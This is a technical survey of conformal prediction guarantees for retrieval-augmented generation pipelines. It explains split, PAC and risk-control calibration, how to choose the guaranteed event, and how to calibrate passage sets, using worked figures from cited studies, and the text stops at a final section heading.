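# Conformal Guarantees for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Pipelines

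## Background: retrieval pipelines and conformal prediction

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions in two stages. A retriever ranks the passages in a collection, such as Wikipedia, by how well they fit the question, and a language model, called the generator, writes an answer from the best few. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique that Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed from the late 1990s, uses a modest number of labelled examples to turn a model's scores into sets with a known error rate. Applied to a RAG pipeline, it replaces one answer of unknown quality with a set of answers that contains a correct one for a share of questions that the user chooses beforehand, such as 90%.

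### One question through the pipeline

Li, Park and colleagues (2023), in *TRAQ*, asked a standard pipeline who starred with Judy Garland in *A Star Is Born*. James Mason is a correct answer, but the pipeline, which used only the top-ranked passage, returned Gary Busey, Judy Garland and Barbra Streisand. Busey and Streisand appeared in the 1976 remake, while Garland made her version in 1954. Most likely, the retriever ranked a passage about the wrong film first and the generator read it accurately. But the generator could also have produced the same names with a good passage about the 1954 film ranked first, if it relied on associations from its training instead.

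The pipeline can fail because the retriever does not fetch the relevant passage (the one annotators labelled as containing what the answer needs) or because the generator answers wrongly despite having it. A user who sees only the answer cannot tell which happened. Fetching more passages may fix a retrieval failure but does little when the generator misreads a passage it already has.

Retrieval failures are common even with a specialised retriever. Li and colleagues trained one on biomedical questions and found the relevant passage among its top 20 results for 75.7% of held-out questions, so the generator lacked the passage it needed for about one question in four. The generator can also fail when the relevant documents are retrieved. *URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of uncertainty in RAG systems, gives an example of this failure but does not measure it. Someone asks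 whether pregnant women can drink coffee, and the retriever returns one document that calls coffee safe and another that warns against too much of it. The model attends mostly to the first and writes a confident, incomplete answer.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The method uses a nonconformity score, a number that is high when a candidate fits the question badly. For passages, Li and colleagues use the negative of the retriever's similarity between question and passage. For a classifier, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, use one minus the probability that the model gives to the true class. The score can be crude because the calibration corrects for that. The user sets an allowed error α, the largest probability of failure they accept, and the procedure runs as follows.

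1. Set aside n labelled examples that played no part in training. These are the calibration set.
2. Score the correct candidate for each one. For a retriever, that is the score of the relevant passage for its question.
3. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the half-brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold.
4. For a new question, score all the candidates and keep every one that scores at or below the threshold.

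"Split" refers to the separation of training data from calibration data. An older variant, full conformal prediction, uses all the data for both purposes, but it requires retraining the model for every possible answer, which is impractical for a large language model.

The TRAQ experiments use n = 300 calibration examples. At α = 0.10, 301 × 0.9 = 270.9, which rounds up to 271, so the threshold is the 271st smallest score. Twenty-nine of the 300 relevant passages score worse than that. Using the 270th score would leave out exactly a tenth of the calibration set, and the extra rank accounts for the new question, which is the 301st member of the group. This correction matters more as n shrinks. With eight examples, the formula gives rank 9, but there are only eight scores, so the threshold becomes infinite and the set has to contain every candidate. At a 90% target, a finite threshold requires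 at least nine examples.

### Why it works

The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration and test examples would not change their joint distribution. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that this is weaker than independence. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but so are draws without replacement from a finite pool, as when a researcher randomly splits a dataset into calibration and test halves. Exchangeability is not guaranteed when a researcher calibrates on last year's questions and deploys on this year's.

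Suppose no two scores are equal. When the score of the new question's correct candidate is sorted together with the 300 calibration scores, it is equally likely to hold any of the 301 positions, because every order is equally likely. It falls in the lowest 271 positions with probability 271/301, or 90.03%. When it does, at most 270 calibration scores lie below it, so it cannot exceed the 271st smallest calibration score, and step 4 keeps the candidate. Ties can only raise the coverage, which is the probability of keeping the correct candidate. Without ties, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1), here a third of a percentage point.

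The argument doesn't depend on the quality of the model or the distribution of the data, but it does require the score to be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration set. In an exercise by Angelopoulos and colleagues, the guarantee fails when someone picks whichever of two models has the lower error on the calibration data and then calibrates it on the same data. A RAG pipeline has many settings that can be chosen this way (the prompt, the number of passages, the model), so this is probably the easiest way to void the guarantee by accident. Using a separate tuning set avoids the problem. Li and colleagues used 300 examples for tuning and another 300 for calibration.

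### Limits of the guarantee

The 90% is a rate over many questions, not the probability that the set for a particular question contains the correct answer. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine two groups of people, one making up 90% of the population and the other 10%. If the sets always contain the truth for the large group and never for the small one, coverage is exactly 90%. At a medical help desk, the large group might be people asking about common drugs and the small group people asking about rare ones. The small group would get no protection, even though the desk's claim of 90% coverage would be true.

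If the designer can define groups of questions in advance, a separate threshold for each group gives 90% coverage within it, provided the group has enough calibration examples. Guaranteeing 90% coverage for every individual question is harder. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when the inputs vary continuously, any method that does so for every data distribution must return useless sets.

The guarantee also places no limit on the size of the set. A rule that ignores the question and returns every candidate with probability 90%, and nothing otherwise, has 90% coverage even for each individual question, but it is useless. Conformal prediction with a bad score tends to become similarly uninformative. Angelopoulos and Bates note that if the scores are random noise, the sets become random samples of the possible labels, just large enough to reach the target coverage. A buyer therefore learns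 very little from a coverage figure reported without an average set size.

### Marginal and PAC guarantees

The guarantee so far is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over questions and calibration sets. Someone building a pipeline has only one calibration set, and the true coverage it gives may be below the target. For n = 300 and α = 0.10, the true coverage from a random calibration set follows a Beta(271, 30) distribution, assuming independent data and no ties. Its mean is 90.03% and its standard deviation is about 1.7 percentage points, and a little under half of all calibration sets give true coverage below 90%. More data narrows the spread, and Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 examples, which typically puts coverage between 88% and 92%.

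A PAC guarantee (the letters stand for "probably approximately correct") deals with the unlucky draw directly. The user names a second number, δ, and the requirement becomes that with probability at least 1 − δ the calibration set actually drawn gives coverage of at least 1 − α. Li and colleagues use a binomial rule for the threshold. Let k\* be the largest whole number k for which

P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ k) ≤ δ.

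The threshold is then the score at rank n − k\*, so that it misses at most k\* calibration examples. With n = 300 and α = δ = 0.10, k\* is 22 and the rank is 278. A slightly too tight threshold that truly misses 10% of all questions would miss 30 out of 300 on average, and 22 or fewer only about 7% of the time. Allowing 23 misses would raise that chance to just over 10%, which exceeds δ.

| n = 300, target 90% | Marginal | PAC, δ = 0.10 |
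|---|---|---|
| Rank of the threshold score | 271 | 278 |
| Calibration misses allowed | 29 | 22 |
| Chance that true coverage is below 90% | about 47% | about 7% |
| Smallest n with a finite threshold | 9 | 22 |
| Assumption about the data | exchangeable | independent, same distribution |

The last row shows a real drawback of the PAC version. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that it needs the quantiles of the calibration scores to settle near the true ones, which exchangeability alone does not ensure. When the data are independent, the rule works as expected. Across 20 random seeds, Li and colleagues found that the PAC thresholds kept the measured coverage of each stage above target almost every time, whereas the marginal thresholds kept it near the target. Even then, δ allows up to one calibration set in ten to fall short, and users cannot tell whether theirs is one of them.

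### Risk control

Coverage treats every miss alike, but some failures vary in degree, such as the share of an answer's claims that no passage supports. Risk control replaces the miss with a loss between 0 and 1 and looks for pipeline settings whose average loss stays below a limit α with confidence 1 − δ. In Learn then Test, a procedure that Angelopoulos and Bates describe, the designer lists a finite number of settings and tests, for each, the hypothesis that its true average loss exceeds α. If the average loss R on the n calibration examples is below α, a valid p-value is exp(−2n(α − R)²). A Bonferroni correction then accepts only the settings whose p-value is below δ divided by the number of settings, and with probability at least 1 − δ every accepted setting respects the limit. The procedure suits pipelines because a setting may combine several thresholds and the loss need not rise or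 fall steadily with the setting. But a longer list makes each setting harder to accept. With 300 examples, α = δ = 0.10 and 100 settings, each p-value must be below 0.001, while a setting with no loss on any example only reaches 0.0025, so the procedure accepts nothing. With ten settings, an average loss of up to about 1.2% would pass. Sharper p-values reduce this problem somewhat.

### When two answers count as the same

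Step 4 above assumes a list of candidates and a clear fact about which one is correct. A ranked list of passages fits that well enough, but free text does not, because the same answer can be worded in different ways. Li and colleagues give the example of one answer that calls deep learning a subset of machine learning and another that calls machine learning a superset of deep learning. If one of these were the reference answer, a procedure that compared strings would count the other as a miss. It would also misjudge the model's confidence, because the probability of an answer is split among its phrasings and each phrasing looks unlikely. The designer therefore needs a rule for when two answers are the same. Li and colleagues group sampled answers by meaning and treat each group as one candidate.

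Nguyen and colleagues avoid the problem by rewriting open questions as multiple choice, so that there are few candidates and exactly one is correct. Their coverage figures therefore apply to choosing among given options, not to writing an answer.

The guarantee depends on the rule the designer picks for deciding whether an answer matches the reference. The TRAQ experiments counted an answer as correct if its Rouge-1 score against the reference, a measure of shared words, was above 0.3. Under that rule "James Stewart" would count as correct when the reference is "James Mason", since half the words match. The 90% guarantee holds only by that standard, so a reader judging a claimed guarantee should ask for the matching rule before anything else about the generator.

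### Why two 90% stages do not make a 90% pipeline

Suppose a builder calibrates the retriever to keep the relevant passage for 90% of questions, and the generator to cover a correct answer for 90% of questions when it has that passage. In the worst case, the two stages fail on entirely different questions, and the pipeline loses either the passage or the answer on 20% of questions even though each stage meets its target exactly. Kotte (2026) reports in *PASC* that three independent stages that each cover exactly 90% all succeed together only 72.9% of the time. Kotte also tested a real three-stage pipeline that found names in news text, linked them to a knowledge base and assigned each a type. With every stage calibrated at 90%, the whole pipeline reached 86.5%. Nearly all of its failures fell in the fifth of sentences that were hardest for the first stage, and this overlap is probably why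 the result was so far above 72.9%. The pipeline did no retrieval for a generator, so the 86.5% figure does not carry over to RAG.

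## Deciding what the guarantee should cover

In Kotte's measurements, all three stages were right on 86.5% of sentences. If a RAG pipeline had to meet that standard, it would fail whenever the retriever missed the labelled passage, even if the answer was correct. Kotte distinguishes the certified event, which calibration controls, from the deployed event, which determines whether anyone can rely on the output. A builder has to define the deployed event first to know which examples to label and how to score them.

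### Events that published methods guarantee

Li and colleagues calibrate a passage set, then an answer set. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) starts from a single claim and returns the passages that support it and the passages that refute it. Other methods return one answer. *BalanceRAG* (Jia, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lets the system decline to answer and limits the errors among the answers it gives. *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2025) splits a long answer into claims and deletes the doubtful ones.

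In the table, q is a question, R(q) its relevant passages, C(q) the passages the pipeline keeps, and A(q) the answer set. The third column gives a useless way to satisfy each guarantee.

| Event | Formula | Useless way to satisfy it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passage set contains a relevant passage | P(C(q) ∩ R(q) ≠ ∅) ≥ 1 − α | Keep every passage | Li and colleagues; Jenkins and Cardei |
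| The passage set contains all relevant passages | P(R(q) ⊆ C(q)) ≥ 1 − α | Keep every passage | Jenkins and Cardei |
| The answer set contains a correct answer | P(some answer in A(q) is correct) ≥ 1 − α | Return every conceivable answer | Li and colleagues |
| Few accepted answers are wrong | P(answer is wrong, given that the system answers) ≤ α | Answer almost nothing | Jia and colleagues |
| An average loss stays below a limit | E[loss(q)] ≤ α | Depends on the loss | Jia and colleagues, for the share of questions sent to retrieval |
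| Every retained claim has support | P(the reference answer entails all retained claims) ≥ 1 − α | Delete every claim | Feng and colleagues |

The limits from Jia and colleagues hold with confidence 1 − δ over the calibration set. The other guarantees are marginal, though Li and colleagues also give PAC versions of theirs. Coverage should be reported with the average set size, a limit on accepted errors with the share of questions answered, and a claim guarantee with the number of claims left.

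"Support" in the last row means support from the reference answer. A language model judges each claim in the calibration set using the question, the reference answer and the retrieved documents, and the guarantee assumes that those judgements are correct.

### The same question under different guarantees

Suppose the question is who starred with Judy Garland in *A Star Is Born*. If the pipeline keeps a cast list of the 1954 film and two passages about the 1976 remake, and the generator returns Gary Busey and Barbra Streisand, the question is a success under the passage guarantee and a failure under the answer guarantee. If the pipeline keeps only passages about the remake, but the generator produces James Mason from its training data, the question is a failure under the passage guarantee and a success under the answer guarantee. Li and colleagues think this second case is common enough to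 explain why their answer sets usually covered more questions than the target required.

Their method returned five names for this question: Judy Garland, James Mason, Lady Gaga, Sid Luft and Danny Kaye. That is a success for an answer set, since a person who checks all five will find Mason. A system that shows at most one name might show Lady Gaga, which would be a wrong accepted answer. If it declined to answer, the question would not count toward the error rate among accepted answers, but the user would still not know who the co-star was.

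An answer made of claims can also be accurate without answering the question. If a pipeline retained only the true sentence "George Cukor directed the 1954 film," it would satisfy the claim guarantee as long as the reference answer mentioned Cukor, even though it had not named the co-star.

A limit on average loss is weaker than the claim guarantee. Let the loss be the share of an answer's claims that lack support. If every answer contains ten claims and exactly one is unsupported, the average loss is 0.10, which meets a 10% limit even though every answer contains an unsupported claim. A system that meets the claim guarantee for 90% of answers also meets the 10% limit, because its average loss is at most 0.10. Jia and colleagues add a limit on the share of questions sent to retrieval to control cost, but this does not bound errors.

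### Keeping the right passages and keeping only right passages

A passage guarantee controls how often the relevant passage scores above the threshold, but not how many of the passages above the threshold are relevant. These two properties are easy to confuse because both are described in the same words. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026) derives the first from conformal prediction, then mistakenly concludes that a passage scoring above the threshold comes from the right source with probability 1 − α.

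Suppose each question has 20 candidate passages, one of them relevant. The threshold keeps the relevant passage for 90% of questions and an average of four irrelevant passages per question. Over 1,000 questions, the pipeline keeps 900 relevant passages and 4,000 irrelevant ones, so only 18% of what it keeps is relevant. The conformal guarantee still holds, but it can't rule out this result because calibration uses only the scores of relevant passages.

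The same split exists for claims. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026) defines a "no-false" guarantee, that the output contains no false claim, and a "no-miss" guarantee, that it contains every true claim the model produced. The no-false guarantee can remove almost all of an output when true and false claims are interleaved. The no-miss guarantee avoids that by letting some false claims through.

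### Eligible questions

Many guarantees apply only to questions that meet certain conditions, which are often harder to find in a paper than the headline coverage. Li and colleagues require two conditions besides independent data. The retriever must place the relevant passage in its top 20, and the generator, given that passage, must produce a correct answer at least once in 30 samples. They collected 1,000 questions that met both conditions from each dataset and drew the calibration, tuning and test questions from those, so their measured coverage applies only to such questions.

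Real users also ask ineligible ones, and neither they nor the system can tell which is which. If e is the share of eligible questions, a 90% guarantee on those questions gives this much over all questions:

P(success) ≥ e × 0.90.

The biomedical retriever has a 75.7% success rate, so the retrieval condition alone gives a floor of 0.757 × 0.90, or about 68%. The second condition lowers it further. If the generator could answer 90% of the remaining questions from the right passage (an invented figure), the floor would be about 61%.

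These are lower bounds. Actual coverage could be higher because the generator sometimes answers correctly without the passage, which the guarantee doesn't count. The 75.7% is an estimate from 469 questions, with a standard error of about two percentage points, so the 68% could plausibly be between 65% and 72%. The 75.7% may also overstate how well the retriever would do in practice, because the collection held only 56,795 passages, all of which the benchmark's questions mention. A hospital searching millions of documents would probably see a lower rate.

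Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MiRD*, write the same relation in terms of failures, for a generator without a calibrated retriever. If m is the share of questions for which no sampled answer is correct, and α′ is the failure rate on the rest, then

overall failure = m + (1 − m) × α′.

To keep overall failure at α, the builder has to hold the failure rate on eligible questions to α′ = (α − m)/(1 − m), where m is the share of ineligible questions. If m is 5% and α is 10%, α′ is 5.3%, so the eligible questions need almost 95% coverage. If m is 10%, α′ is zero, which allows no selection errors.

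The size of m depends heavily on the rule for matching answers. Hu and colleagues drew 20 answers per TriviaQA question from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. No sample was correct for 0.4% of questions when an answer needed a sentence similarity of 0.5 to the reference, and for 7.6% when it needed 0.7. A more lenient rule therefore counts more answers as correct and makes more questions eligible.

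Other methods treat the condition differently. *ConU* (2024), which calibrates sampled answers, assumes that every test question has an acceptable answer among the samples. Jenkins and Cardei write the condition into their theorem, which covers only claims with at least one annotated passage in the retrieved pool, and warn that the result does not guarantee factual correctness. In a small live pilot, their system sometimes gave a verdict when the evidence was missing. *Sample then Identify* (2024) bounds the combined rate of sampling and selection failures. Allowing 5% for each gives at most 9.75% in total.

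### Giving missing passages an infinite score

The usual remedy is to keep the ineligible questions in the calibration set and give them a score of infinity. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions with no correct sampled answer. Wang, Kuang and colleagues argue against filtering because it changes the distribution of the calibration questions, so they no longer resemble the questions users ask. *Conformal Prediction under Partial Verification* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies the remedy to retrieval. Its score is the rank of the first relevant passage, or infinity when the pool contains none.

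The rest of the procedure stays the same. With 300 calibration questions and α = 0.10, the threshold allows 29 misses, which now have to cover both questions whose relevant passage is missing from the pool and questions whose passage is in the pool but scores badly.

In general, with m missing passages among n calibration questions, the threshold is finite only if

(m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

For the biomedical retriever, about 73 of 300 questions would have infinite scores. The threshold, which is the 271st smallest score, is then infinite, and the smallest allowed error with a finite threshold is 74/301, or 24.6%. (Wang and colleagues print this floor as m/(n + 1). That omits the infinite score which their own threshold rule adds for the new question, so it is slightly too low.)

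An infinite threshold tells the pipeline to return all 20 candidates, but that set contains a relevant passage for only about 76% of questions. Yu and colleagues account for pools that contain nothing relevant. When some pools are like this, conformal prediction still guarantees that the probability of getting both a finite threshold and a set with no relevant passage is at most α. A builder who gets an infinite threshold has no 90% guarantee for the pool, even if the software reports one.

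If the relevant passage is missing from the pool for 24.3% of questions, any rule that selects from the pool, conformal or not, misses it on at least 24.3% of questions, however good the score. Reaching 90% coverage would require passages from outside the pool, and without a ranking of those passages, that means returning the whole collection. The first check is therefore a simple count of how often the relevant passage is in the pool. If the miss rate exceeds the allowed error, no selection from that pool can meet the target, and the options are a deeper pool, a better retriever, a larger α or a guarantee on a different event.

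Passing the check doesn't guarantee useful sets. Suppose 25 of the 300 calibration questions have no relevant passage in the pool. The threshold is then the 271st smallest of the 275 finite scores, so it has to keep the relevant passage for 98.5% of the questions that have one, which probably means keeping most of the pool. Even if the true miss rate is 9%, about 30% of calibration sets of this size will contain 30 or more misses and give an infinite threshold.

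A builder who guarantees answers should instead count the calibration questions for which the whole pipeline never samples a correct answer. The result may be better than for passages, since the generator can answer some questions from memory. Drawing more samples helps only up to a point. Yu and colleagues used pools of 256 solutions per mathematics problem, and 9.6% of the problems still had no correct solution from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The figure was 6.4% for the 3-billion-parameter version, so neither model's pools could support a 5% allowed error.

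### Adding "I do not know"

Li and colleagues instead propose counting "I do not know" as the right answer to questions the generator cannot answer. They labelled questions by whether GPT-3.5 could answer them correctly when given the relevant passage, then trained a classifier to predict the label from the question and the passage. The classifier was right on 95% of 1,725 test questions.

That accuracy guarantees little by itself. If one question in ten were unanswerable, a classifier could miss half of those and still be 95% accurate. The guarantee comes from a separate threshold, which Li and colleagues calibrate only on unanswerable questions. The classifier estimates how likely the generator is to fail on each question, and the answer set includes "I do not know" when the estimate for a new question reaches the threshold.

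The threshold has to be near the bottom of the calibration confidences. With 300 unanswerable calibration questions and α = 0.10, it is the 30th smallest confidence, so a new unanswerable question reaches it at least 90% of the time. The published description puts the threshold near the top, which would add "I do not know" for only about a tenth of unanswerable questions. Li and colleagues report that the experiments met their targets, so the mistake is probably in the description, not the code.

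The final proof also needs a correction. Let a be the share of answerable questions. Success means a correct answer in the set for an answerable question, and "I do not know" in the set for an unanswerable one. Then

P(success) = P(correct answer in set | answerable) × a + P("I do not know" in set | unanswerable) × (1 − a)

≥ (1 − α) × a + (1 − α) × (1 − a) = 1 − α.

The published version has ≤ where the second line has ≥, which would make 1 − α an upper bound on coverage instead of a lower bound. It also leaves out the two conditions, which matter to the builder. The answer sets must reach their target among answerable questions, and the "I do not know" rule must reach its own target among unanswerable ones.

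Even with the correct proof, the extension removes only the condition on the generator. The classifier was given the relevant passage during training and calibration, so the retriever still has to find that passage, and the floor for the biomedical questions stays at about 68%. Nobody has labelled the relevant passage for a new question, so the builder also has to choose which passage to give the classifier.

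One way to avoid both problems is to label each calibration question by whether the pipeline ever produces a correct answer from its own retrieved passages. Every question then belongs to one of the two groups, even if a passage is missing. But the classifier would have to recognise missing evidence, and if it did so badly, the threshold would drop until most sets included "I do not know".

The theorem does not limit how often answerable questions also get "I do not know", or determine how many successes are real answers. If 60% of questions are answerable, a 90% guarantee could be met by correct answers to 54% of questions and "I do not know" on 36%. Anyone judging such a claim should ask for the two figures separately.

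### Matching the event to the use

Guaranteeing a set of passages is reasonable when a person reviews the output. Jenkins and Cardei argue that a reviewer mainly wants at least one trustworthy passage to inspect, and can discard the others. Larger sets mainly add reading time, so set size matters most after coverage. A reviewer may also need to see disagreement between sources. One of their test claims is that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed by 10 February 2020, and two revisions of the same Wikipedia paragraph give 40,625 and 40,627. A method that looks only for support would return the first figure and miss the second. Their method puts each figure in its own set. If the pool contains evidence for both sides, the guarantee is 90% for each side and at least 80% for the two together.

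When a system answers automatically, nobody is there to choose from a set of candidate answers, so a guarantee on the error rate among accepted answers fits better. If a system answers 500 of 1,000 questions and gets 45 wrong, that rate is 9%. A 10% limit on wrong answers as a share of all questions would be much weaker, because the system could answer 200 questions, get 100 of them wrong and still comply. The first system answers only 455 questions correctly, and its operator must also decide what happens to the 500 it declines.

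Auditing citations involves two checks that need different calibrations. To check that an answer hasn't ignored relevant evidence, the auditor needs every relevant passage. Jenkins and Cardei obtain this by scoring each calibration claim by its worst-scoring relevant passage instead of its best, which gives sets at least as large as scoring by the best would. The auditor also needs to check that each citation supports its sentence. A guarantee that relevant passages are included doesn't ensure this, because it allows any number of irrelevant ones. Feng and colleagues' claim guarantee doesn't ensure it either, since a sentence can agree with the reference answer while its citation points to a passage about something else. A builder who wants this guarantee could define the loss as the share of citations that fail to support their sentences, have people label the citations in the calibration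 answers, and use risk control to keep the average loss below a limit.

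## Calibrating which passages to keep

A retriever scores every candidate passage, so the passage set is the easiest part of a pipeline to calibrate. Rouzrokh, Faghani and colleagues (2024) published an early method in *CONFLARE*, with medical question answering in mind. It uses split conformal prediction, with higher scores indicating better matches. For each calibration question, they find the highest-ranked passage that contains the answer and record its similarity to the question. The cutoff is the similarity that a share 1 − α of these passages reach, and the generator receives every passage above it. For a system that answers patients' questions about their medicines, they suggest writing several hundred questions about timing, dosage and complications in patients' language.

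The cutoff is a plain percentile, which leaves out the extra rank for the new question. With 300 questions this matters little, since the guaranteed coverage at α = 0.10 drops from 90.0% to 89.7%, but with 20 questions it drops to 85.7%. A worse problem is that the published pseudocode sorts the similarities from highest to lowest and then uses a percentile function to get the value at 1 − α. Library percentile functions normally ignore the order of their input, so code that copied this line at α = 0.05 would return a similarity that only 5% of the relevant passages exceed. Counting how many calibration passages exceed the cutoff would catch the mistake.

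Rouzrokh and colleagues also let a language model do the labelling. It writes a question from a sampled passage and later checks which retrieved passages answer it. This saves manual work, but a question written from a passage probably reuses its words, so the passage scores higher than it would for a patient's own question. The cutoff is then too strict, and coverage on real questions falls below the promised level. If the model accepts a passage that doesn't contain the answer, it stops too early and records too high a similarity, which also makes the cutoff too strict. If it overlooks a good passage, it records a lower similarity, which only makes the retrieved set larger. *CONFLARE* reports no measured coverage, so its guarantee depends on the general theorem and on how well the calibration questions match real ones.

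### Comparison with a fixed top-k

Most pipelines keep the same number of passages, k, for every question. *Efficient Conformal Prediction via Cascaded Inference with Expanded Admission* (Fisch, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) shows that conformal prediction reduces to this rule when a passage's score is its rank, with k as the calibrated threshold.

Choosing k by habit gives no such guarantee. In *Principled Context Engineering for RAG*, Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues (2025) cut documents retrieved from NeuCLIR, a retrieval benchmark, into snippets of about 500 characters. The top 30 snippets for each query contained 76% of the relevant ones, and the top 25 contained 68%.

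In *Streamlining Conformal Information Retrieval via Score Refinement*, Intrator, Cohen and colleagues (2024) found that a calibrated similarity threshold needed more passages on average than a calibrated k, even though a threshold can return two passages for one question and fifty for another. They tested both rules on FIQA, a set of financial questions, and SciFact, a set of scientific claims, using two embedding models (which turn texts into vectors for comparison). The table gives the average number of passages kept at α = 0.10, with the measured coverage in brackets.

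| Dataset and embedding model | Raw similarity threshold | Calibrated k | Rescaled similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIQA, BGE-large | 418 (0.89) | 90 (0.87) | 57 (0.86) |
| FIQA, E5-Mistral | 144 (0.91) | 38 (0.89) | 33 (0.90) |
| SciFact, BGE-large | 231 (0.91) | 31 (0.91) | 14 (0.85) |
| SciFact, E5-Mistral | 69 (0.91) | 19 (0.95) | 15 (0.93) |

Raw similarity does badly because its scale differs between questions. For some questions even the best passage has a low similarity, and a threshold loose enough for those lets in hundreds of irrelevant passages for the others. Intrator and colleagues therefore rescale the scores within each question before calibrating. A passage with similarity s at rank r gets

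t = (s / s_max) × 1 / log(1 + r^λ),

where s_max is the question's highest similarity and λ is a tuning constant between 0 and 1. The order of passages within a question stays the same, and only comparisons between questions change.

The rescaled sets are the smallest in every row, but with BGE-large they also have the lowest coverage. On SciFact, a set of 14 passages at 85% coverage is not directly comparable to one of 31 at 91%. That dataset had only 150 calibration and 150 test queries, so a shortfall of five points could be chance. The four-point shortfall on FIQA is about two standard errors and harder to attribute to chance. The E5-Mistral rows are better evidence for rescaling, since coverage is at or above target and the sets are still somewhat smaller than with a calibrated k.

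Rescaling also removes a useful warning, since a low s_max can mean that the collection contains nothing relevant. After division by s_max, the top passage gets the same score for every question, so the pipeline keeps at least one passage even when nothing in the collection answers the question. Intrator and colleagues assume that every question has a relevant document, and list this assumption as a limitation.

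The dataset's difficulty matters more than any of these choices. On FEVER, where factual claims are checked against 5.4 million Wikipedia passages, the raw threshold kept 4.8 passages on average for 90% coverage. On FIQA, whose collection is about a hundredth of that size, reaching the same coverage with the same embedding model took 418 passages.

### At least one relevant passage, or all of them

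Many questions have several relevant passages. Fisch and colleagues give the example of the claim that Michael Collins took part in the Apollo mission to the moon. The articles on Apollo 11, Collins and a 2019 documentary each support it independently. If annotators had labeled the documentary article as the evidence, ordinary conformal prediction would have to keep it, even if the set already contained the other two.

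They avoid this by scoring each calibration question by its best relevant passage. With s(q, p) as the nonconformity score of passage p for question q,

S_min(q) = min of s(q, p) over the relevant passages p.

S_min, the lowest score among a query's relevant passages, is at or below the threshold exactly when the pipeline keeps at least one relevant passage. On FEVER claims with a 90% target, calibrating on a single labelled sentence gave sets averaging 13.8 sentences, which contained usable evidence 98% of the time. Calibrating on S_min gave sets averaging 4.0 sentences, which contained usable evidence 90% of the time. *CONFLARE* applies the same rule, because the first passage in the ranking that contains the answer is also the best-scoring passage that contains it.

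To keep all the relevant passages, the builder takes the maximum:

S_max(q) = max of s(q, p) over the relevant passages p.

Suppose a question has three relevant passages with scores 0.05, 0.30 and 0.80, and the threshold is 0.60. The pipeline keeps the first two, so the question counts as a success under "at least one" and a failure under "all".

Missing labels affect the two rules differently. If annotators missed some relevant passages, S_min can only be too high, which loosens the threshold, so the guarantee still holds. S_max can only be too low, which makes the threshold too tight, so the pipeline drops relevant passages more often than α allows. A claim to keep "all relevant passages" therefore depends on how thoroughly annotators searched for them, and they cannot label every passage in a collection of millions as they can in a pool of a dozen.

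Some questions need two passages together, and "at least one" fails them. To work out how old Judy Garland's co-star was when the 1954 film came out, a generator needs the cast list and James Mason's date of birth, and either alone would satisfy the guarantee. The builder can instead label groups of passages that are jointly sufficient, score each group by its worst member, and calibrate on the best group:

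S(q) = min over sufficient groups G of (max of s(q, p) over p in G).

This score is at or below the threshold exactly when every passage in at least one sufficient group is kept, so the standard conformal argument applies. This approach requires more annotation, but coverage does not suffer if annotators miss a sufficient group.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles*, use a middle option for selecting sentences from documents, which also applies to passages. They guarantee that with probability 1 − α the output keeps at least a fraction β of the relevant items. If a question has m relevant passages, its calibration score is the ⌈βm⌉-th smallest of their nonconformity scores. With β = 0.8, this is the eighth smallest score for a question with ten relevant passages. For a question with two, it is the larger score, so the rule is the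 same as requiring both passages.

### Separate sets for and against a claim

The two-sided method of Jenkins and Cardei gives the clearest measurement of the downside of requiring "all". A natural language inference model, which estimates whether one text supports or contradicts another, gives each claim-passage pair a support probability and a contradiction probability. The nonconformity score is one minus the support probability for the supporting set, and one minus the contradiction probability for the refuting set. Each set has its own threshold, computed only from calibration claims that have labelled evidence on that side.

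They tested it on VitaminC, a dataset that pairs a claim with different revisions of one Wikipedia paragraph, some supporting the claim and others refuting it. They added six unrelated passages to each claim's pool, calibrated on 2,000 claims and tested on 2,000 others. The table gives results for the supporting set, where coverage means keeping at least one supporting passage.

| Rule | Coverage | Passages kept | Share of kept passages that support the claim |
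|---|---|---|---|
| Single strongest passage | 0.645 | 0.68 | 0.948 |
| Support probability of at least 0.7 | 0.752 | 1.66 | 0.601 |
| Conformal, α = 0.20 | 0.830 | 2.03 | 0.566 |
| Conformal, α = 0.10 | 0.921 | 3.26 | 0.445 |
| Conformal, α = 0.05 | 0.966 | 4.87 | 0.332 |

Keeping only passages that the model rates at least 70% likely to support a claim misses the evidence for a quarter of the claims. Calibrating at α = 0.10 lowers the cutoff to about 8%, and more than half of the passages kept at that level do not support the claim.

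When Jenkins and Cardei tried many fixed cutoffs directly on the test claims, a cutoff of 0.10 gave about 91% coverage with 3.07 passages, practically the same trade-off as calibration. The benefit of calibration is that it reached this trade-off without using the test claims.

With "at least one" calibration at α = 0.10, the set contained every supporting passage for only 45.7% of claims. Calibrating on the worst-scoring supporting passage raised that to 91.6%, and the average set grew from 3.26 to 8.31 passages. The larger sets might be acceptable to someone checking one claim, but someone checking hundreds would have about two and a half times as much to read.

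On the refuting side, coverage at α = 0.10 was 0.929. Both sets succeeded for 84.3% of the 1,196 test claims with evidence on both sides, above the guaranteed 80%.

### What a better scorer buys

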